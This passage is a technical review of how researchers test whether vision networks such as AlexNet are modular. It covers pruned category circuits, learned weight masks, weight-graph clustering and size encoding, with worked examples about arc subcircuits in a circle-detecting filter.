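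Removing kernels cumulatively, in order of their scores, reduces this risk. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with circuits for distinguishing living from non-living things. The circuits were often large, but removing the 20 highest-ranked connections brought faithfulness below 0.1 in all four models. For conv4:53, the experimenter could plot the response to each rotation against the number of kernels removed. If the wiring is separate, the response to the target arc should fall well before the others.

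If the subcircuit keeps only about a dozen of the kernels that feed directly into conv4:53, an even more thorough test is to try every combination of them. Yavuz did this with neurons in a second task, where changing the activations of a group of 12 could switch the model's answer, by testing all 4,096 subsets of each group. Changing a few neurons was often enough to switch the answer, and in many cases two sets with no neurons in common could each do it. The same test on the kernels would show which combinations the response to an arc depends on, and whether any of them also affect the response at other rotations.

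Rajaram et al. and Kwon et al. ran removal tests on their circuits, showing that necessity can be tested in convolutional networks. Neither study removed the kernels for one rotation of a shape and measured the response to another rotation.

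## Judging whether the representation is modular or distributed

The separate subcircuits for arcs at different rotations all lie within one filter, conv4:53. Whether a whole network is modular is a broader question. It comes from a long dispute about the human brain, where some regions of the visual cortex respond most strongly to faces and others to bodies, scenes or written words. *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks* (Andrade and Konkle, 2025) describes three accounts of how such a system recognises categories. Andrade and Konkle chose AlexNet because researchers can inspect all of its connections, which they cannot do in a brain.

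On the distributed account, every neuron and connection contributes something to recognising every category. On the specialised account, some parts serve only one kind of category. On the routing account, which lies between these two, parts of the system matter more for some categories than for others, and the routes for different categories separate further with each layer. The accounts lead to different expectations about category circuits, the sets of connections that a network needs to recognise each category.

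| Account | Size of one category's circuit | Connections that two categories share |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed | Nearly the whole network | Nearly all, in every layer |
| Specialised | A small part of the network | Few or none in the specialised parts |
| Routing | Large in early layers, small in later ones | Most in early layers and fewer in later ones, with more sharing between related categories |

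These expectations hold only if the circuits contain exactly the connections the network needs. A pruning method that keeps many unneeded connections will make any network look distributed, and one that picks arbitrarily among interchangeable connections will make it look modular.

### Removing the units that respond to faces

The routing account comes from Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*. They trained AlexNet on ImageNet photographs without category labels, using a method that optimizes the network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same photograph. They then looked for units that responded more to faces than to other kinds of image, and did the same for bodies, scenes and words. Such units appeared in every layer they examined, and were more common and more selective in deeper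 layers.

To find out what these units do, Prince and colleagues added a final layer that sorted photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They then set all the face units to zero and measured how often the right category was among the network's top five predictions. This accuracy fell by an average of 53.2 percentage points in the ten worst-affected categories. Removing the scene units instead raised accuracy in the same ten categories by 2.4 points. ImageNet has no category for faces, and the worst-affected categories included dog breeds and objects often photographed with people, such as seat belts. When they removed the same number of units at random, the effect did not vary meaningfully between categories.

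These results are hard to reconcile with a fully distributed account, which predicts that the damage from any removal would spread over all categories. Prince and colleagues accept that units throughout the layer carry information about faces, including units that prefer other things, but they argue that recognition uses only some of this information: "Distributed representation does not entail distributed functional readout." In support, they penalised the weights of the final layer until 85.4% were close to zero, which lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The main results also held with an ordinary final layer, so the penalty did not create them.

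Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, have since compared face and scene units in networks trained without labels with the corresponding regions of the human brain. In a broad set of tests, the units reproduced most of the differences between the regions. This result makes such networks better models of the brain, but it is evidence about the units' responses, not their wiring. Similarly, the removal experiments show that different categories depend on different units, but not which connections lead to those units or how many of the connections the categories share.

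### Circuits for AlexNet's 1,000 categories

Andrade and Konkle examined the connections directly by extending the pruning method of Hamblin and colleagues from filters to AlexNet's 1,000 output units, one for each category. They scored each weight much as ActGrad does, averaged the scores over several images of the category, and removed the lowest-scoring weights first. A stable ranking required at least four images per category.

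An output unit matters only in competition with the other 999, so matching its original activation is less important than giving the right label. Andrade and Konkle therefore measure circuit substitution accuracy (CSA). They run an image through the full network, replace the activation of one output unit with the activation from its pruned circuit, and check which category now has the highest output. The measure rewards correct uses of the category's label and subtracts a correction for false alarms. On the most natural reading, for category $c$,

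$$\mathrm{CSA}_c = \frac{\text{images of } c \text{ labelled } c}{\text{images of } c} - \frac{\text{other images labelled } c}{\text{other images}}$$

Pruning can also raise or lower the unit's activation for all images at once. To correct for this, they set the unit's bias to whatever value gives the highest CSA.

The Harvard group has published three sets of results. The first was a May 2025 conference abstract, *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, and the second was Andrade and Konkle's paper. The third, *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits* (Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez, 2026), changed the method in two ways. It used sign-aware pruning, which removes positive and negative connections separately so that a circuit keeps a balance of excitation and inhibition. It also set how much to prune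 from each layer according to how much the pruning harms performance.

| Results | Connections kept | Performance compared with the full network | Overlap between categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, smallest adequate circuits | 5.0% (median) | 85% | From below 1% to above 99% |
| May 2025, best-performing circuits | 13.3% (median) | 188% (median) | Not given separately |
| 2025 paper | 45.3% or 54.7% (mean) | 90.9% | High for most pairs |
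| May 2026 | 6% | 2% more accurate | High in early layers, low in later ones |

The 2025 paper has two possible values because its use of "sparsity" is ambiguous. Andrade and Konkle report an average sparsity of 45.3%, with a standard deviation of 16.2 points. Hamblin and colleagues, whose method they extend, use the word for the share of connections kept. But Andrade and Konkle also describe pruning as a sweep over "increasing circuit sparsities", which suggests the share removed. The circuits therefore kept either 45.3% or 54.7% of the connections on average. Either way, they were many times larger than the smallest circuits in the two abstracts, which raises the IoU expected by chance to about 0.29 or 0.38, respectively.

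Different performance targets explain part of the difference in size. The smallest circuits from May 2025 had to reach only 85% of the original CSA, whereas the 2025 paper allowed a smaller loss. That paper also pruned in two stages. It first pruned the fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from the whole previous layer, until the CSA fell below a threshold, and then pruned the convolutional layers. If both stages used the same threshold, the second could have removed little. The 2026 method avoids this problem by choosing how much to remove from each layer.

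A percentage for the whole network also depends mostly on the fully connected layers. The first of these, layer 6, has 9,216 × 4,096 weights, or about 38 million, while the five convolutional layers together have fewer than 3 million. In the 2026 circuits, an average of about 93% of the weights in layer 1 remained but only 5.2% of those in layer 6. The total was 6%, so someone who saw only that figure might think the circuits were small in every layer.

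### How a circuit can outperform the full network

The 188% figure is surprising because removing most of the network nearly doubled measured performance. The May 2025 abstract suggests that the full network uses inhibition to settle competition between interfering pathways. A circuit for one category would have fewer competing pathways, so it would need less inhibition.

But the definition of CSA allows a less interesting explanation. Andrade and Konkle chose circuits using 20 images from each category, so each category had 20 target images and 19,980 others. Suppose the full network labels 10 of the 20 correctly and gives the same label to 10 of the others. Its CSA is 0.50 − 0.0005, or about 0.50. Now suppose pruning and a stronger bias toward that label produce a circuit that gives it to 19 of the 20 and 500 of the others. The circuit's CSA is 0.95 − 0.025, or about 0.93, which is 185%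 of the original. Yet only 19 of the 519 images given that label belong to the category, compared with 10 of 20 before.

The numbers in this example are invented, and the abstract gives no false-alarm rates. But if AlexNet's baseline was about 50%, as in the 2025 paper, then 188% of it is about 94%, far above AlexNet's accuracy when choosing among 1,000 categories. This suggests the circuits gained accuracy by favouring their own category. Reporting false alarms separately, or the accuracy after replacing all 1,000 outputs with those of their circuits, would show how much of the gain is real. The 2026 result needs the same check, although a 2% improvement requires much less explanation.

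Pruning by these scores may also have removed too much inhibition. Andrade and Konkle describe each score as an estimate of a weight's contribution to the output and do not mention taking absolute values. If the scores kept their signs, pruning would have removed inhibitory connections first, and the output unit would have responded more strongly to its own category and to others. Sign-aware pruning prevents this, and the more modest improvement in the 2026 circuits is consistent with that explanation.

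### Connections in 3 circuits and connections in hundreds

In the 2026 results, the median connection in layer 6 appears in only 3 of the 1,000 circuits. It would be easy to conclude that the categories are almost completely separate there, but the density of the circuits shows otherwise. If each of 1,000 circuits keeps 5.2% of the layer's connections on average, the average connection appears in

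$$1000 \times 0.052 = 52$$

circuits. At least half of the connections appear in 3 or fewer, so they contribute at most 1.5 to that average. The other half must therefore appear in about 101 circuits each, on average. If connections in 3 or fewer circuits make up more than half of the layer, a smaller group has to account for the rest, and its members must be even more widely shared.

If every circuit picked 5.2% of the connections at random, the number of circuits per connection would have a standard deviation of about 7, and nearly all connections would appear in between 30 and 75 circuits. The median is instead 3, which is strong evidence that a minority of connections serve many categories. The median does not determine how much two categories overlap, as these invented patterns show.

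| Pattern in layer 6 | Average circuits per connection | Median | Average IoU of two circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every circuit picks 5.2% at random | 52 | About 52 | 0.03 |
| Just over half the connections in 3 circuits, the rest in about 101 | 52 | 3 | 0.05 |
| 90% of connections in 3 circuits, 10% in 493 | 52 | 3 | 0.30 |

In the last pattern, most connections are specialised, but most of each circuit is shared because widely shared connections make up nearly all of it. A study that reported only one of these facts could therefore support either side of the dispute. A histogram of how many circuits each connection belongs to would show which pattern is closest to AlexNet's.

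Andrade and colleagues also found that sharing declines with depth, as the routing account predicts. The densities alone explain part of this decline, since the IoU expected by chance falls from 0.87 in layer 1 to 0.03 in layer 6. The pooled circuits for living and non-living things are stronger evidence for routing. They separated gradually through the early convolutional layers, and in the later fully connected layers many connections served almost exclusively one group or the other. Separate random choices for each category would not sort the connections this way.

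Two circuits can overlap by more than 99%, as some pairs from May 2025 do, and still lead to different labels. Each output unit has its own 4,096 weights from the last hidden layer, so two outputs can combine the same units in different proportions.

### Learning which weights a task needs

Other researchers have tested modularity without scoring the connections. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, freeze a trained network and attach an adjustable switch to each weight. They then train only the switches on part of the original task. If $w$ stands for the weights and $b$ for the settings of the switches, the training minimises

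$$\mathbb{E}_b\big[\mathcal{L}(w \odot b)\big] + \alpha \sum_i l_i, \qquad b_i \in \{0,1\}, \quad P(b_i = 1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-l_i}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the error on the chosen part of the task, $w \odot b$ means that each weight is multiplied by its switch, and $l_i$ controls how likely switch $i$ is to be on. The second term pushes switches off unless they are needed for the task. After training, the weights whose switches are more likely on than off form the mask for that part of the task. Because the switches are trained together, this method can find combinations of weights that individual scores miss. But training rewards any combination that solves the task, so the masked network may not work the same way as the original.

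In one experiment, the networks learned to add or multiply two numbers, with an extra input specifying the operation. The mask for multiplication contained 3.8 times as many weights as the one for addition, so the IoU could not exceed 0.26. Csordás and colleagues therefore also divided the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller mask, which gives 1 when one mask contains the other. The two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers, so there was some specialisation.

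The next experiment is more relevant to the arcs. A network had to add two pairs of numbers, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. One set of weights could in principle have performed both additions. Csordás and colleagues learned a mask for each pair and inverted each mask to remove exactly the weights that pair used.

| Weights kept in an ordinary feedforward network | Accuracy on pair 1 | Accuracy on pair 2 |
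|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Mask for pair 1 | 100% | 1% |
| All except the mask for pair 1 | 20% | 94% |

Answers ran from 0 to 99, so 1% accuracy is no better than guessing. A recurrent network separated the pairs even more cleanly, with 2% and 100% in the last row. The two masks passed the tests for separate wiring even though they carried out the same operation. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where inputs and outputs are than on how similar the tasks are.

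The same explanation could apply to the circle detector, because arcs at different rotations reach it through different oriented filters. In that case, the split between rotations would not mean that the network represents the arcs as different things.

Csordás and colleagues also tested convolutional networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. They learned one mask using all the classes, then another without the photographs of one class. They kept the connections to the missing class's output, so that any damage had to come from earlier layers. With the second mask, the network was much worse at recognising the missing class but only slightly worse at the others. When they left out aeroplanes, for example, the network mistook them for birds and ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds.

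This is evidence that some weights matter mainly to one class, but it probably overstates how neatly the network divides by class. The mask was trained without photographs of aeroplanes, so the label "aeroplane" was always wrong. The switches could therefore reduce the error by suppressing that label, rather than only dropping weights that were no longer needed.

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) later used learned masks on tasks with two known parts. In one task, a network had to pick the odd one out of four drawings. The other three showed one shape inside another and touching it. Lepori and colleagues trained two convolutional networks and a vision transformer to more than 99% accuracy, then learned one mask for "inside" and another for "touching". They tested each mask on drawings that broke only one of the two rules. They also removed the masked weights from the full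 network.

If a network handles the two rules separately, the weights selected by the "inside" mask should do better when the odd drawing breaks that rule, and the remaining weights should do better when it breaks the other rule. Lepori and colleagues found this pattern in many of their image and language models, although most did not separate the rules perfectly. The results show that ordinary training can produce modular wiring for tasks designed to have two independent parts. Photographs are not divided into parts this way, so it is harder to predict how far the finding extends to them.

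### Looking for groups in the weights alone

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, look for modules without choosing a task or running any images. They treat each filter in a convolutional network as a point and connect filters in neighbouring layers by lines. The strength of a line is the total size of the weights in the kernel between the two filters. An algorithm called spectral clustering then divides the filters into 12 groups, looking for strong connections within groups and weak ones between them. The quality of a division into groups $X_1, \dots, X_k$ is its normalised cut:

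$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

The numerator is the total strength of connections from group $i$ to filters outside it, and the denominator is the total strength of all connections at the group's filters. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's connection strength that leaves the group. A perfectly modular network would score 0.

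Uneven weights can produce some grouping by chance, so Filan and colleagues also shuffled the weights within each layer and divided the shuffled networks the same way. They made 100 shuffled copies of each network trained on ImageNet.

| Network | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled (mean) | Share leaving a group, trained | Share leaving a group, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.800 | 8.213 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
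| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 65.8% | 70.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.125 | 4.185 | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Inception-V3 | 2.906 | 2.938 | 24.2% | 24.5% |

Every trained network in the table was more clusterable than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled copies, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. But the effect is small. In VGG-16, nearly two thirds of the connection strength was between groups. Inception-V3 looks much more modular, but most of its grouping comes from the parallel branches in its design, so its shuffled copies score almost the same. An earlier version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), described trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

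Smaller convolutional networks often showed no learned grouping. Of five trained on handwritten digits without special measures, none was more clusterable than all 50 of its shuffled copies. Filan and colleagues also tested whether groups form because different parts of a network specialise in different kinds of image. They trained simple networks without convolutions on digits, on drawings of vertical lines, and on a mixture of both. The mixture gave an n-cut of 7.96, between 7.36 for lines and 8.88 for digits. It should have given the lowest n-cut if the two kinds of image had led to separate groups. The researchers warn that the result may not generalise because the drawings were artificial.

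Groups of units identified from a network's weights need not correspond to functions. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) tested this by comparing each group with 19 random sets of the same number of units from the same layer. The tests measured how much the network's performance fell when a group's units were removed, and whether those units responded to similar things. Groups were especially important more often than chance would predict, but on average they were not always more important than the random sets. Units in a group reliably tended to respond to similar image features, but not to the same class labels. The groups therefore seem to reflect visual features more than categories.

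Csordás and colleagues criticise clustering because two functions can share a unit but reach it through different weights. Clustering puts the circle detector conv4:53, for example, in a single group whether its kernels for the top and right arcs are separate or identical. It also uses only the size of the weights, so it treats excitation and inhibition alike. A network could have many filters with separable subcircuits and still show no clusters of units.

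### Where networks lose track of size

Researchers can also test in which layers tolerance arises. Graziani, Lompech and colleagues (2020) did this for size in *Interpretable CNN Pruning for Preserving Scale-Covariant Features in Medical Imaging*, because a network that ignores the size of a cell nucleus discards information that helps identify tumours. They used photographs of albatrosses, kites and racing cars. For each layer, they used a linear regression, which computes a weighted sum of the filters' average activations, to try to predict how much of the picture the object filled.

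In InceptionV3, predictions of size for new photographs improved through the network until they explained 85% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.85$), then worsened in the last layers before the output. Networks with random weights scored around zero in almost all layers, so the information about size came from training. Graziani and colleagues attribute the poor predictions in early layers to small receptive fields, and the decline near the output to the network learning to classify objects regardless of size.

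They then removed all layers after the peak and used the shortened networks to estimate the area of nuclei in images of breast-cancer tissue. The average error fell from 81.85 to 54.93 pixels for InceptionV3 and from 70.08 to 54.76 for ResNet50. InceptionV3 also became better at identifying an image's magnification. Its agreement with the true values, measured by a statistic that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.435 to 0.571. ResNet50 improved much less, from 0.610 to 0.623.

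This kind of pruning shows that individual filters can tolerate changes in size while their layer as a whole still encodes size. If one filter responds slightly more to small circles and another to large ones, their relative activity indicates the size even though both respond to a wide range. Because the pruning cuts off whole layers, it cannot show whether one filter uses the same kernels for different sizes. The fall near the output is less certain evidence that the size information is gone, since a linear regression would miss any encoded nonlinearly.

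### Separate arcs in a network without modules

Separable subcircuits in one filter do not make a network modular. Suppose, for example, that four arc detectors, for the top, right, bottom and left of a circle, feed four later filters. One later filter detects circles, and the others detect different arrangements of the same arcs. Every arc detector connects to every later filter through its own kernel, and all 16 kernels are equally strong. In each later filter, the final kernels for different arcs do not overlap.

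The eight filters can be divided into two groups, each with two arc detectors and two later filters. The connection strengths of the filters in each group add up to 16, and half of that leads to the other group. No other division into two groups separates them better. Shuffling the strengths changes nothing because they are all equal. The weight graph therefore has no learned modules, although all four later filters have separable subcircuits.

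Category circuits could overlap completely in the same network. Photographs of wheels and clocks both contain whole circles, so both categories may need the circle detector and all four of its arc kernels. Two arcs could therefore have an IoU of 0 in the filter while the categories have an IoU of 1 in this part of the network. The arc experiment compares parts that often appear together in one photograph, whereas the category experiments compare objects that usually appear in different photographs.

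Researchers could connect the two kinds of experiment by extracting the arc subcircuits and the 1,000 category circuits from the same copy of AlexNet. For each kernel in an arc subcircuit, they could count the category circuits that contain it. If the kernels for the top and right arcs appeared in the circuits of the same categories, the separation would be a detail of how the network builds circles. If they appeared in the circuits of different categories, the routes to those categories would already diverge at the level of shape parts.
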